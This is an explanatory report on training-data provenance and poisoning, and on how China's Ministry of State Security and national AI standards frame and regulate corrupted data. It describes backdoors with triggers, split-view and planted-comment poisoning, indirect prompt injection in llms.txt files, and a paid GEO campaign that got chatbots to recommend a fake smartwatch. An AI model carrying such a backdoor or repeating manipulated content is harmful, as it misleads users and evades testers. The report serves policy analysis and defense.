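# Training data provenance as national security and ideological defense: how governments describe the threat and whether their controls work

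## What provenance is and how training data can be corrupted

Training data provenance is the record of where an AI model's training data came from, who handled it and what they changed. Dataset curators and copyright lawyers have cared about it for years. Security services in China, the United States and Europe have since taken it up because large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mostly from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Some of these services fear sabotage, such as a model that misbehaves when given a particular trigger. Some also treat a text's origin as an ideological question and want to keep certain texts out of a model even if nobody has tampered with them. Judging either warning requires knowing how a document gets from a web page into a model and who can alter it along the way.

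### From a web page to an answer

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about the safety of a dam. The newspaper controls the text, as does anyone who can get into its website, with or without permission. Readers can add to the page if it has a comment box. A government that supplies the paper's copy can choose the wording before publication. If the paper closes and its web address lapses, whoever buys the address can put different content there. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency published with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, calls this last method split-view poisoning. It works because some datasets are only lists of addresses, so people who download the content later may get a different text from the one the list's compiler saw.

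Next, a crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages, copies the article. Many training sets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl saved 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, and 479 million of the page addresses were new to the archive. The crawler's operator decides what to fetch, and site owners can ask it not to crawl their sites. An outsider can't choose which pages are saved, but can add text to many pages in the hope that the crawler saves some of them.

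The developer then reduces each page to plain text and discards most of the collection. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and code, and its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the number of documents left at each stage. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filtering by length, symbols, repetition, spam and language (English only) left 38.8 billion. Deleting copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The final mix held 3.15 billion web documents, and Common Crawl text made up 76.1% of its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

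No step in that sequence checks whether the dam is safe. Deduplication might even remove the original article, because the Olmo team kept only the document with the latest crawl date from each group of near-identical documents, and that could be a later copy with one altered figure.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planted comments on real pages from Common Crawl and ran them through the Olmo project's extraction and filtering tools. A little over one attempt in a thousand would have reached the training set. Most attempts failed because few pages have a comment section. Text in automated adverts did not get through, because a crawler like Common Crawl's saves the page before the adverts load. Site owners, crawl operators and developers each control part of the route into the training set, and the attacker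 directly controls none of it. But the filters were designed to remove bad writing and text in the wrong language, not to detect deliberate attacks.

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model then reads the corpus and learns to predict each next token. The article slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Afterward, only a trace of the article remains in those weights, with no record of the newspaper it came from. Someone with access to the developer's storage or code could still change the data at this point, but a member of the public could not. Removing the influence of a bad document may require training the model again, which is expensive.

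Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model with a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that organizations typically get these examples from crowdworkers or open-source contributors and find them hard to vet. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) adds outside contractors as a source. An adversary might infiltrate them, though there is less research on how practical that would be. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) makes a distinction that is useful for assessing threats, which is that any web user can try to influence pretraining, but the later stages require access that web users do not have.

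The article can also reach a chatbot after training. Many chatbots fetch web pages or documents while they answer, a process called retrieval, which doesn't change the model's weights. If the newspaper edits its article in the morning, a chatbot can repeat the edit that afternoon, even if its training data was clean.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by what they control. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's weights (for instance by offering a doctored model for download), or outside material that the model reads while running. An attacker may also have only query access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers.

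### Provenance, integrity and truth

A good provenance record for the dam article would give its web address, the date of capture, the crawler's operator and every later change. Definitions differ on what else the record should include. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) defines lineage as the path data took through systems, and provenance as that path plus who created the data, under what authority and with what rights. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of AI datasets, also counts licensing as part of provenance.

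Data integrity is a narrower property, meaning that nobody has altered the data without authority since a known point in time. The usual check is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if even one character in the file changes. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to whoever holds a particular key.

Suppose the ministry that runs the dam issues a signed statement that the dam has passed inspection, when there was no inspection. The statement is false, even though the signature verifies, the archived copy matches its hash, and the record accounts for everyone who handled it. Suppose also that an engineer correctly writes in an anonymous post that the dam wall has a crack, and the post passes from forum to forum until it has lost its date and original address. The post then has almost no provenance, and there is no way to check its integrity, although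 it is true.

The phrase "since a known point in time" also matters, because if an attacker changes the article before the archive hashes it, the hash will protect the altered version from then on.

Official documents tend to conflate these ideas. The NSA guide uses a US intelligence definition that makes provenance part of integrity, so that how far anyone can trust data depends on its origin and history, and on whether it obeys certain rules. Yet the same guide quotes a warning that content credentials, which are signed records of origin attached to a media file, do not by themselves let anyone determine whether the content is true. The absence of credentials is also uninformative because, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out, using them is voluntary and a screenshot is enough to remove them.

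### Six things that go by one name

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering training data so that a model behaves as the attacker wants. Policy writers often use the term more broadly. INSS, an Israeli security think tank, applies it to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behavior users changed within a day in 2016 by talking to it. INSS also applies it to manipulation of Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION, the Russian-linked Pravda network of websites, and altered medical data about the drug warfarin. These cases have different culprits and would need different defenses. In the wider debate, people use the term for at least six things, of which only backdoors and planted falsehoods clearly fit the definition.

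A backdoor is hidden behavior that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. A coding assistant might write sound code until the phrase appears, and then write code with a security hole. Ordinary testing can easily miss this because the testers don't know the phrase. The attacker may not need much text, since about 250 documents were enough in one well-known experiment. Backdoors are the closest of the six to classic sabotage, and they best justify the alarm in official warnings.

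Planted false content works without a trigger. The attacker wants the model to give everyone a certain answer, so anyone who asks the right question can catch it. Graf and colleagues tested this by adding text that praised Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. Their pretrained models picked up the bias. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced it, and in the larger models little was left. This is encouraging, but all the models were very small by current standards, so the result doesn't settle what happens in a commercial system.

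Retrieval manipulation targets the pages a chatbot fetches while answering. Marketers use a milder form, generative engine optimization (GEO), in which they publish web content designed to change what AI systems say or recommend. A harsher form, indirect prompt injection, hides instructions to the model in the page. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which websites publish for language models to read, and found such injections in a few. Rules about training data do not cover retrieval manipulation, whose effect can start within hours and ends when the page disappears or the chatbot stops fetching it.

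State-coordinated media is a different problem. It is news text that a government scripts, places or curates, whichever outlet prints it. The officials who produce it write for newspaper readers and may never have thought about AI, but crawlers collect their work in bulk anyway. Because the text is fluent, a filter that scores prose quality is unlikely to reject it. Its provenance record can also look fine, listing an outlet, an address and a date but omitting the ministry that wrote the copy. Calling this an attack on AI would require evidence that somebody aimed it at models, which the volume of text alone does not provide.

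Many of the faults in training data are probably accidental. Web pages contain errors, spam and stale facts, and exact copies made up 67% of the documents left after the Olmo team's first filters. Developers who scrape the web now also pick up other models' output, including its mistakes, without meaning to. The NSA guide lists duplicates, statistical bias and missing metadata under "maliciously modified data". It grants that some of these faults are unintentional, but the heading can lead developers to look for an attacker when they only need to clean the data.

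Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. Complaints usually come from the stronger model's owner, who regards it as copying. "Corruption" is an odd word for this, since the stronger model doesn't change and the copied answers may all be accurate. The copier needs only what NIST calls query access. NIST also describes a related attack, model extraction, in which the attacker tries to learn details of a model's architecture or weights, whereas distillation copies its behavior. People who use the copy have a separate concern, that it may have inherited behaviors from a model whose own training data is unknown.

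### How little of this anyone records

Most developers would struggle to produce the dam article's history if an inspector asked for it. In 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative* described a decline in efforts to document what goes into new models. Three years later, Darapaneni and colleagues still describe the provenance of most large training corpora as thinly documented.

Much provenance information is missing from the start. The copy of Common Crawl's index on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, records each page's host, language, file type, fetch result and a pointer to the stored bytes, but not its author or publication date. Developers would have to extract those from the page itself, and they often don't. A comparison in *CORTEX* (2026) lists four well-known web datasets (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) as having no extracted metadata of this kind.

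Commercial suppliers add another layer between a model's developer and the people who originally collected the data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the sources of its 245 billion raw web pages as "third-party providers" and a selected part of Common Crawl. An inspector with only that description cannot ask the original collectors what they saved or when.

Dataset builders can keep better records. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, merged duplicates to cut 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts, but kept the duplicates' addresses and capture times. It also kept links between different texts served from the same address, which an investigator would want if a page's content was suspected of having been swapped. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, limited its question-and-answer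 portion to datasets with an audited open license and recognized public-domain sources, and excluded model-written text from that portion.

Both projects chose a limited slice of the available text, and it is less clear that a leading developer could take the same care with everything it collects. Graf and colleagues note that publishing the details also helps attackers, who can study the exact sources and run the same filters on a text before planting it. Even an excellent record of web addresses would not show who wrote a comment under the dam article.

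### Data sovereignty

Governments also care about where data comes from because of data sovereignty, a state's claim to decide where data is kept, who may use it and which data may be used at home. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) drew on discussions among nineteen senior practitioners and found governments turning toward strategic control of data, with formulas such as "open but local". The participants did not agree on what sovereignty means or how far it is achievable. For some states it is a reasonable way to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but elsewhere it can mean restricting data before deciding what the restriction is for. Many governments that pursue sovereignty still rely on foreign cloud services and foreign models.

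Sovereignty is a claim about authority over data and does not establish whether the data is sound. A corpus can be clean or contain a backdoor whether it is held on domestic or foreign servers. The sparse records just described also make the claim hard for a state to enforce. Zable and Verhulst observe that once data has gone into a training pipeline, its later use is difficult to trace or audit.

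### Four questions for a warning or a control

An official warning about "poisoned" or "polluted" data could refer to any of the six problems above, and the control that comes with it may suit a different one. Four questions help to identify which problem a warning describes and whether the control fits it.

1. What harm does the warning describe? A hospital system that fails when it meets a trigger is a different harm from a chatbot that repeats a rival government's account of a border dispute, and a government may care about both.
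2. Who is the adversary, and what can that adversary reach? A stranger with a comment box, a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples and a state news agency need separate answers. With accidental pollution there is no adversary.
3. What remedy do the officials propose, and at which step does it act? Hashes protect data after a certain moment. A list of approved sources acts at collection, and a rule on domestic storage governs location. None of them changes what a chatbot retrieves this afternoon.
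4. What would show that the remedy works? The number of files signed or sources rejected measures effort. Better evidence would come from putting harmless test documents through the pipeline and counting how many get past the control, or from training models with and without it and comparing how they behave.

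## Reading the warnings of China's Ministry of State Security

China's Ministry of State Security oversees the country's intelligence services and secret police. It reports to the Communist Party's top political-legal body (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). Since 2023 it has given the public advice about AI, mostly in short articles on its official account on the messaging app WeChat. At least eight of its public statements between November 2023 and September 2026 deal with AI, but only two, from August 2025 and April 2026, are mainly about corrupted data or models. The others focus more on leaks, hacking or rumors made with AI.

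Several of these statements also appeal to ideological security, the official Chinese term for protecting the Communist Party's ideas and authority from rival ones. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the translator David Cowhig links the term to the Party's governing position and the socialist system.

Ideological security and accuracy are different aims. Suppose a foreign broadcaster correctly reports that officials hid a crack in a dam. A developer who wants an accurate model should keep the article, but an official responsible for ideological security might want it removed because it embarrasses the authorities and comes from abroad. If the article were flattering but false, the developer might want it removed and the official might want to keep it. A filter built for one aim will make mistakes by the standard of the other, so it matters which one the ministry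 has in mind when it calls data polluted.

### Cars, feeds and deepfakes, 2023 to July 2025

The ministry mentioned data poisoning on November 16, 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023) lists it alongside data theft, cyberattacks, economic security and autonomous weapons. The ministry defined poisoning as injecting malicious data into training sets to disrupt a model's normal operation. It said that poisoned data in a smart car's systems could cause accidents, and that poisoning through the media could sour public sentiment. The car example is plainly sabotage, but the media example is vague enough to cover almost anything people read. The ministry named no culprit for either. It asked for clearer laws and supported international exchanges and technical cooperation.

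Ideology appeared in the ministry's warnings in October 2024, in an article mostly about leaks of personal and secret data, phishing by foreign intelligence agencies, and hackers taking over smart home devices and cars. Near the end, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024), the ministry said that hostile foreign forces may exploit recommendation systems, the software that chooses what appears in a user's feed, for "ideological infiltration" of Chinese internet users. This warning concerns which posts people see, and someone can manipulate a feed without changing anything a language model has learned.

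The ministry connected data with ideology on July 16, 2025, in an article about AI as a "hidden weapon". Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) reports the ministry's warning that biased data or deliberately manipulated algorithms can produce "ideologically skewed content", which anti-China forces abroad could use to incite unrest. The ministry thought the danger was greatest early in a sensitive incident, when emotions run high and rumors take the place of missing facts.

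The warning about biased data was a short passage in an article mostly about deepfakes and leaks. The ministry worded it more cautiously than the rest, saying only what can happen. By contrast, it claimed that the authorities had uncovered foreign forces using deepfake videos to mislead the Chinese public, and that Western countries and other foreign actors were running large numbers of accounts to inflame disputes about gender and labor. Global Times' report has no details of either case that an outsider could check.

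### Polluted data, August 2025

Three weeks later, on August 5, the ministry issued a separate notice on training data, mainly about its quality. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports the ministry's warning that training data mixes good material with false information, invented stories and biased viewpoints. The ministry also described "recursive pollution", in which false text written by one model ends up in the training data of the next, so that errors accumulate. The harms it listed were market manipulation, public panic and wrong medical diagnoses.

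Vientiane Times' *China's Ministry of Public Security warns of cyber data pollution*, which reprints a Global Times text, gives more of the remedies. They include classifying and grading data under China's existing cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, assessing risks, and correcting errors at the end of the process. (The reprint credits the police ministry. This looks like a slip, since other Chinese and English coverage names State Security.)

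The ministry did not blame a foreign adversary or mention ideology in either account. "Biased viewpoints" could include political ones, and the ministry said polluted data might mislead public opinion, but its stated concern was the accuracy of models.

The political content in Zou's article comes from Zhang Xi, a professor of cyberspace security at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Zhang warned that adversaries might inject content contrary to China's core socialist values, and pointed to foreign models that had generated separatist content about Xizang, the official Chinese name for Tibet. To protect data sovereignty, he wanted more domestic data collection, national public data platforms and criminal penalties for malicious data poisoning. Because the article's headline is about the ministry's warning, a hurried reader could easily attribute Zhang's views to the ministry.

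The Tibet example is also weak evidence of poisoning. A model trained on the open web has probably been trained on text by Tibetan exiles and foreign journalists, and can repeat their views even if nobody planted the text for that purpose. Zhang said that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the data in the world's large-model datasets, which might be enough to explain the example. Two other experts whom the press consulted that week were less inclined to see a plot. Shen Yang of Tsinghua University told Zou that attempts at manipulation are usually isolated acts, not coordinated conspiracies. In *AI也可能被“投毒”*, an article in a Chinese science weekly (陈, 2025), Dong Jiwei, who heads an AI research institute at the company Tongdun, said that pollution can be deliberate but can also come from careless collection and review.

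By December the ministry had moved closer to Zhang's position. China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press, reports that a ministry WeChat post on everyday AI tools warned of models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives". This complaint is about a model's outlook, and it would stand even if every sentence the model produced were true. Such a bias can also arise without an attacker. The Olmo team, for example, kept only English pages, and a model trained on such a collection would lean toward what English speakers write.

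### The 11.2% figure

The ministry's August notice also said that if just 0.01% of training text is false, a model's harmful output rises by 11.2%, and that if 0.001% is false, it rises by 7.2%. Zou, Global Times, the science weekly and Beijing Review's *Fact Check* all repeat the 11.2% figure and credit it to "research" or "studies" without naming a study.

The most likely source of the ministry's figures is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2025. The study added AI-written medical misinformation to The Pile, a widely used training dataset. According to a press report on the study, reposted as Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, over 10% of answers contained wrong information with 0.01% vaccine misinformation, and over 7% were harmful with 0.001%. The connection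 is an inference, based on the ministry's similar results for the same two shares of false text.

If the inference is right, the 7.2% figure applies to vaccine misinformation and bad medical answers, and is weak evidence of how a model would respond to false text on history or share prices. The effect varied even within the study. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports a test in which replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, also 0.001%, raised harmful content by 4.8%, compared with 7.2%.

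The meaning of "rises by 11.2%" is also somewhat unclear. If a model gave 10 harmful answers per 100 questions before anyone tampered with it, a relative increase of 11.2% would bring that to about 11, while an increase of 11.2 percentage points would bring it to about 21. Kowatek's wording suggests a third reading, in which 11.2% is the share of all answers that were harmful.

The figure also cannot describe the effect of slightly contaminating a clean training set, because no web-scale training set is clean to begin with. In the final Olmo mix, 0.01% of the web documents would be 315,000, and the number containing ordinary mistakes, rumors and spam must be far larger. The experiment measured the effect of adding false text about a narrow subject, which is much more concentrated than the usual errors online.

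The study does support a more modest version of the ministry's warning. The million poisoned tokens amounted to about 2,000 articles of 500 tokens each. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a version of Llama 2 trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. At the same length, those articles would total 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. But $100 only pays for writing the articles, and getting them into a training set is harder, as Graf and colleagues' simulation showed.

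Zhang's statistics in the same China Daily article deserve similar caution because the article does not identify the studies behind them. He said that 5,000 fabricated medical records had raised misdiagnosis rates by 73%, and that three altered image frames had led self-driving cars to mistake pedestrians for garbage bags, with collisions in 92% of tests.

### The Apollo-9 smartwatch

The ministry's next notice about corrupted data followed a 2026 television exposé of paid manipulation of chatbots. Every March 15, Consumer Rights Day, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) airs a prime-time gala about companies that have cheated their customers, and the exposé was one of that year's segments. China Media Project describes the episode in detail.

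CCTV's reporters had asked an industry insider to show how the trade works. The insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System, which was openly on sale on a Chinese e-commerce platform, and spent an afternoon inventing a smartwatch, the Apollo-9. Its features included "quantum entanglement sensing", "black hole-level battery life" and a blood sugar test. The insider then produced and spread AI-written reviews from fictional customers, along with endorsements from fictional experts. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several AI platforms were.

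Sixth Tone, a state-owned English-language outlet in Shanghai, found the services behind this on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, where three-month subscriptions cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (roughly $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in the past year and guaranteed a place among the top three recommendations on any AI platform. The founder of another firm, Lisi Culture Media, said "Every business loves it" and that companies wanted their competitors to refrain while they carried on themselves. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, a commentary by the Chinese data-industry publication 数据猿, says that merchants usually pay a GEO company to cover the web with promotional articles full of the right keywords so that chatbots pick them up.

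Everyone involved in this case is Chinese and has a commercial motive. Developers don't retrain a large model in an afternoon, so the first chatbot almost certainly found the fake reviews through retrieval. Retrieval probably also explains the reports from three days later. Consistent with this, the 21st Century Economic Herald, a Chinese business newspaper, reported that the most vulnerable models draw heavily on platforms such as Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu's Baijiahao, where almost anyone can post. A clean training set would therefore not have kept the Apollo-9 out of the answers.

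Political warnings had nevertheless appeared before the gala. Four days earlier, according to China Media Project, Miao Wei, a senior member of China's national political advisory body, had written in the Party newspaper People's Daily about "value infiltration", "cognitive manipulation" and "model poisoning". In November 2025 an academic in Wuhan had warned in a journal under the same newspaper about data poisoning and "attacks by hostile forces" on government AI systems. China Media Project sees Miao's article as part of a coordinated campaign from the top. The timing is consistent with that but is only circumstantial evidence. The group also notes that Chinese officials have long talked about new media in terms of contamination, from early calls to "purify" the internet to a later campaign against "toxic idol worship". The watch shows that the harm to consumers, at least, was real, and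 China Media Project argues that genuine harm to the public helps to legitimize political restrictions that go too far.

### The "poisoning" trade, April 2026

The ministry addressed the subject in a notice on April 21, Beijing time, five weeks after the gala. *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* (王, 2026), a CCTV report on the notice, begins with the recent exposure of a hidden industry of AI "poisoning". The ministry described two methods.

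The ministry called the first of these data poisoning, and described much the same trade as the gala had. In its account, operators use GEO tools to mass-produce fake product descriptions, reviews and comparisons and post them on online platforms. Models collect this text during training and retrieval, and after repeated learning a small amount of it becomes the "standard answer". This account conflates training with retrieval, which the smartwatch affair helps to separate. It also fits poorly with the ministry's own definition of poisoning as an attack that weakens a model's performance, because a GEO client wants the chatbot to work well and recommend the client's product.

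The second method, model poisoning, plants a backdoor in a model. The ministry said attackers can do this through fine-tuning, plug-ins or altered interfaces, with a keyword or product category as the trigger. It saw this as a direct threat to AI in government, medicine and finance. The mechanism is plausible, but the ministry gave no example of it.

The ministry then turned to the damage, and for the first time made ideology a main heading in a warning about corrupted data. It said that hostile anti-China forces abroad may (可能) use GEO channels to put out false information and political rumors in bulk, smear the Party and government, and carry out ideological infiltration. The April notice presented this as a possibility and described no foreign operation of this kind. The closest it came was saying that some links in the commercial trade cross borders, and that foreign forces could very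 easily exploit the trade. In July 2025, by contrast, the ministry stated outright that foreigners were using deepfakes and fake accounts. An intelligence service might have reasons to hold back a case, so its silence doesn't prove that there wasn't one.

The possibility is still reasonable. If someone can pay 3,600 yuan to have an imaginary watch recommended, a foreign agency could probably buy the same service for a political rumor. It would face more obstacles than a watch seller, since Chinese platforms and chatbots censor political content much more heavily than advertising. The notice does not discuss how much difference this censorship would make.

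Other writers soon dropped the "may", and anyone who read only their versions would think that China had reported a foreign attack. The 数据猿 commentary said that, according to the ministry, hostile and extremist forces abroad *are* using GEO to spread rumors. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an OECD entry in an incident database, describes risks "amplified by cross-border exploitation and foreign interference". The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated.

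The ministry also listed damage to "data sovereignty", but under that heading it described distorted statistics and regulatory data leading to bad decisions. That is a problem of accuracy and integrity, and a domestic company could cause it as easily as a foreign one. The ministry mainly asked AI operators to check where their text comes from and set up a way to trace it. Tracing would help an investigator find out who supplied a bad fine-tuning set. It would help against the fake watch reviews only if operators also traced the pages their chatbots retrieve.

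Enforcement fell largely to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which that same month began a campaign against AI abuses, including data poisoning. 凤凰网's *中央网信办专项行动：剑指AI数据投毒、生成合成内容标识落实不到位等乱象* (2026) reports that in the first phase the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and took down over 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets. The regulator did not say how many of these cases involved poisoning or what was wrong with the nine datasets, so readers cannot tell from the totals how common poisoning is.

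### Relay services and the minister's article, June to September 2026

On June 8 the ministry warned about leaks again, this time through relay services, middlemen that give Chinese developers access to foreign models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which their makers don't officially offer in mainland China. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry accused some operators of storing users' data without adequate encryption, so that it could leak or be sold. The ministry was also concerned about unauthorized transfers of data across the border. Here it fears what Chinese users send out, rather than what comes in, as with poisoning.

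The most senior statement so far is a signed article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. Chen says that AI directly threatens China's "ideological security", but his text does not support reading this as a warning about training data, even though the April notice had tied ideology to poisoned data.

*中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (金融界, 2026) gives the Chinese wording of the six risks that Chen lists. Under the first, which includes ideological security, he says that hostile forces and people with ulterior motives abuse deepfake audio and video, AI-generated text and images, and automated accounts to produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk, and so wage "public opinion warfare" and "cognitive warfare" against China. People can do all of this without tampering with training data, so a rule about the origin of that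 data would do little to stop them, particularly if they used models from abroad.

Chen mentions data "poisoning" once, under the fifth risk, the strain AI puts on social governance. He says opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify existing social biases, but he names no foreign adversary there and does not mention ideology. The other four risks are cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign technology controls, and military uses of AI. On cyberattacks he names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, though, as Martin points out, he does not allege that anyone has used either against China.

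The internet regulator had classified the data problem in a similar way two weeks earlier. At a press conference on September 1, Wang Lihong, an official in its cybersecurity bureau, listed five AI risks. According to 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), Wang treated bias in training data as one of the technology's inherent weaknesses. Prejudice and discrimination can enter the data on purpose or by accident, and the model then learns to produce discriminatory content.

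Chen's remedies are also broad. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarizes them as closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring AI risks, more research on chips and software, and faster lawmaking. The summary does not mention provenance records or any check on training data. The April notice is the source to cite for the ministry's own claim that foreigners might corrupt AI for ideological ends, and any citation should keep the notice's "may".

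## Applying China's rules on what a training set may contain

The rules that China's internet regulator administers already required Chinese developers to do much of what the ministry asked for in its April notice. These rules are far more specific than the ministry's warnings and include numerical limits on how much unacceptable material a training set may contain.

The binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, whose Article 17 calls for a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a February 2024 technical document set the standard for that assessment. The document is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards.

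Two national standards took effect on November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), numbered GB/T 45654 (hereafter the services standard), covers an AI service as a whole. Its companion, GB/T 45652 (hereafter the data standard), covers pretraining and fine-tuning data in more detail. The "T" means that a standard is recommended rather than mandatory. But the services standard lists filing with the regulator among the work it supports, so a developer who ignored it could expect questions from the regulator. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei companies, which are subject to the rules, helped to draft both standards.

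### What counts as a failing item

All the numerical limits depend on a list of 31 risks, which appears almost word for word in both TC260-003 and the services standard. An item of data fails if it contains any of these risks.

The list begins with eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values". The first three are incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security, interests or image, and incitement of separatism. The rest cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, "false and harmful information", and anything else the law prohibits. The second group is nine kinds of discrimination. Five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as invasion of privacy, bring the total to 29. The last two risks are inaccurate and unreliable content, which apply mainly to services with higher safety requirements,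 such as medicine and finance.

Political content comes first on the list but carries no extra weight in the pass rate, where a call for revolution and a pirated novel each count as one failure. Developers do have to look harder for political content, though. Their keyword library must contain at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but there is no minimum for copyright or privacy.

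A foreign broadcaster's accurate report that officials hid a crack in a dam could fail this test because it harms the national image. A false but flattering report about the dam would fail only if an assessor judged it both false and harmful, or if the service was of a kind that needs higher accuracy. A 98% pass rate therefore does not show that 98% of the items are true.

### From the first source to the filing

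The developer samples each proposed source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content falls under the first 29 risks, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples again and may not train on the source if the share exceeds 5%.

The outcome of an assessment depends heavily on what counts as a source, which under the services standard can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. Suppose a dataset contains equal amounts of text from 1,000 websites, and 20 of them publish only prohibited material. The dataset is acceptable if it is assessed as one source, because only 2% of its content fails, but those 20 websites would be excluded if each site were assessed separately. Assessing each site is stricter, but it would be an enormous job for anyone using an archive with as many hosts as Common Crawl.

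Developers also need several sources for each language and each type of data. The data standard requires every source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Read literally, this would limit a developer to 100 sources of Chinese text, which makes no sense if each website is a source. The standard's assessment method applies the 1% figure to open-source datasets, which is more workable.

Foreign data is allowed, but developers must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch. Neither standard gives a ratio, and the assessor only looks for a record that the developer mixed the two. "Foreign" means from outside mainland China, whatever the language, so a Chinese-language newspaper in Taipei or Hong Kong is a foreign source. TC260-003 also banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The services standard's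 requirements do not repeat that ban, though much of the blocked text would presumably still be excluded because of its content.

Next, the developer filters all the data using keywords, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) or human checks, and then samples the result. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass, so up to 160 in a sample of 4,000 may fail. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. For 10 million documents, the minimum software sample would be one million, of which up to 20,000 could fail.

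All three documents give these figures but apply them differently. TC260-003 makes them requirements for the training data as a whole. The services standard applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, but puts them in an appendix marked "for reference". The data standard puts them in its main text and, like TC260-003, calls for sampling from the training data as a whole. The software check uses the same kinds of keyword lists and classifiers as the filter, so it will tend to miss whatever the filter missed.

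The developer must keep records throughout. For web data, these include the address of each item or of the page it came from. For data from another organization, the developer records the dataset's name and supplier and keeps the contract or license. The developer may use a commercial supplier's data only if the supplier makes commitments about the data's source, quality and safety and provides supporting evidence. An inspector could therefore ask for the paperwork behind a phrase like "third-party providers", which is all the Beam report gives the public. Developers who fine-tune on another model's output, as in distillation, must record the model's provider and version and the date they obtained the output.

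The developer then tests the finished model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 risks. Two further sets of at least 300 questions each test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first set and no more than 5% of those in the second. The second set comes from a bank that must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model has to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects to pass.

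Finally, the developer submits an assessment report with its filing. Under TC260-003, developers may do the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. If they do it themselves, the company's legal representative must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment. If the developer fails one provision, the assessor concludes that it partially meets the requirements and must explain why in the report. TC260-003 does not specify what the regulator should do with such a report.

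Filing applies to public services that could shape opinion or mobilize people. Apps that only call a model already on file go through a lighter procedure. They register with the local internet regulator and must display the model's name and number. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the national regulator's latest notice, counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions by October 31, 2026. It omits the number of rejections, which would be more useful for judging how strict the process is.

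### Which requirements would detect tampering

Most of the requirements concern content or origin. In the table, "required" means that a developer must meet the item to comply with the standard, which is itself only recommended.

| Requirement | What it checks | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No more than 5% failing content per source | Content | Required |
| Filtering of all data | Content | Required |
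| Samples with 96% and 98% pass rates | Content | Required in the data standard, "for reference" in the services standard |
| Web addresses, contracts and licenses | Origin | Required |
| Domestic data alongside foreign data | Origin | Required, but with no ratio |
| Labels for each training batch | Origin and handling | Required |
| Review of specialist fine-tuning data for invented or altered content | Tampering | Required, but with no set method |
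| Regular inspection of the model for backdoors | Tampering | Required, but with no pass mark |
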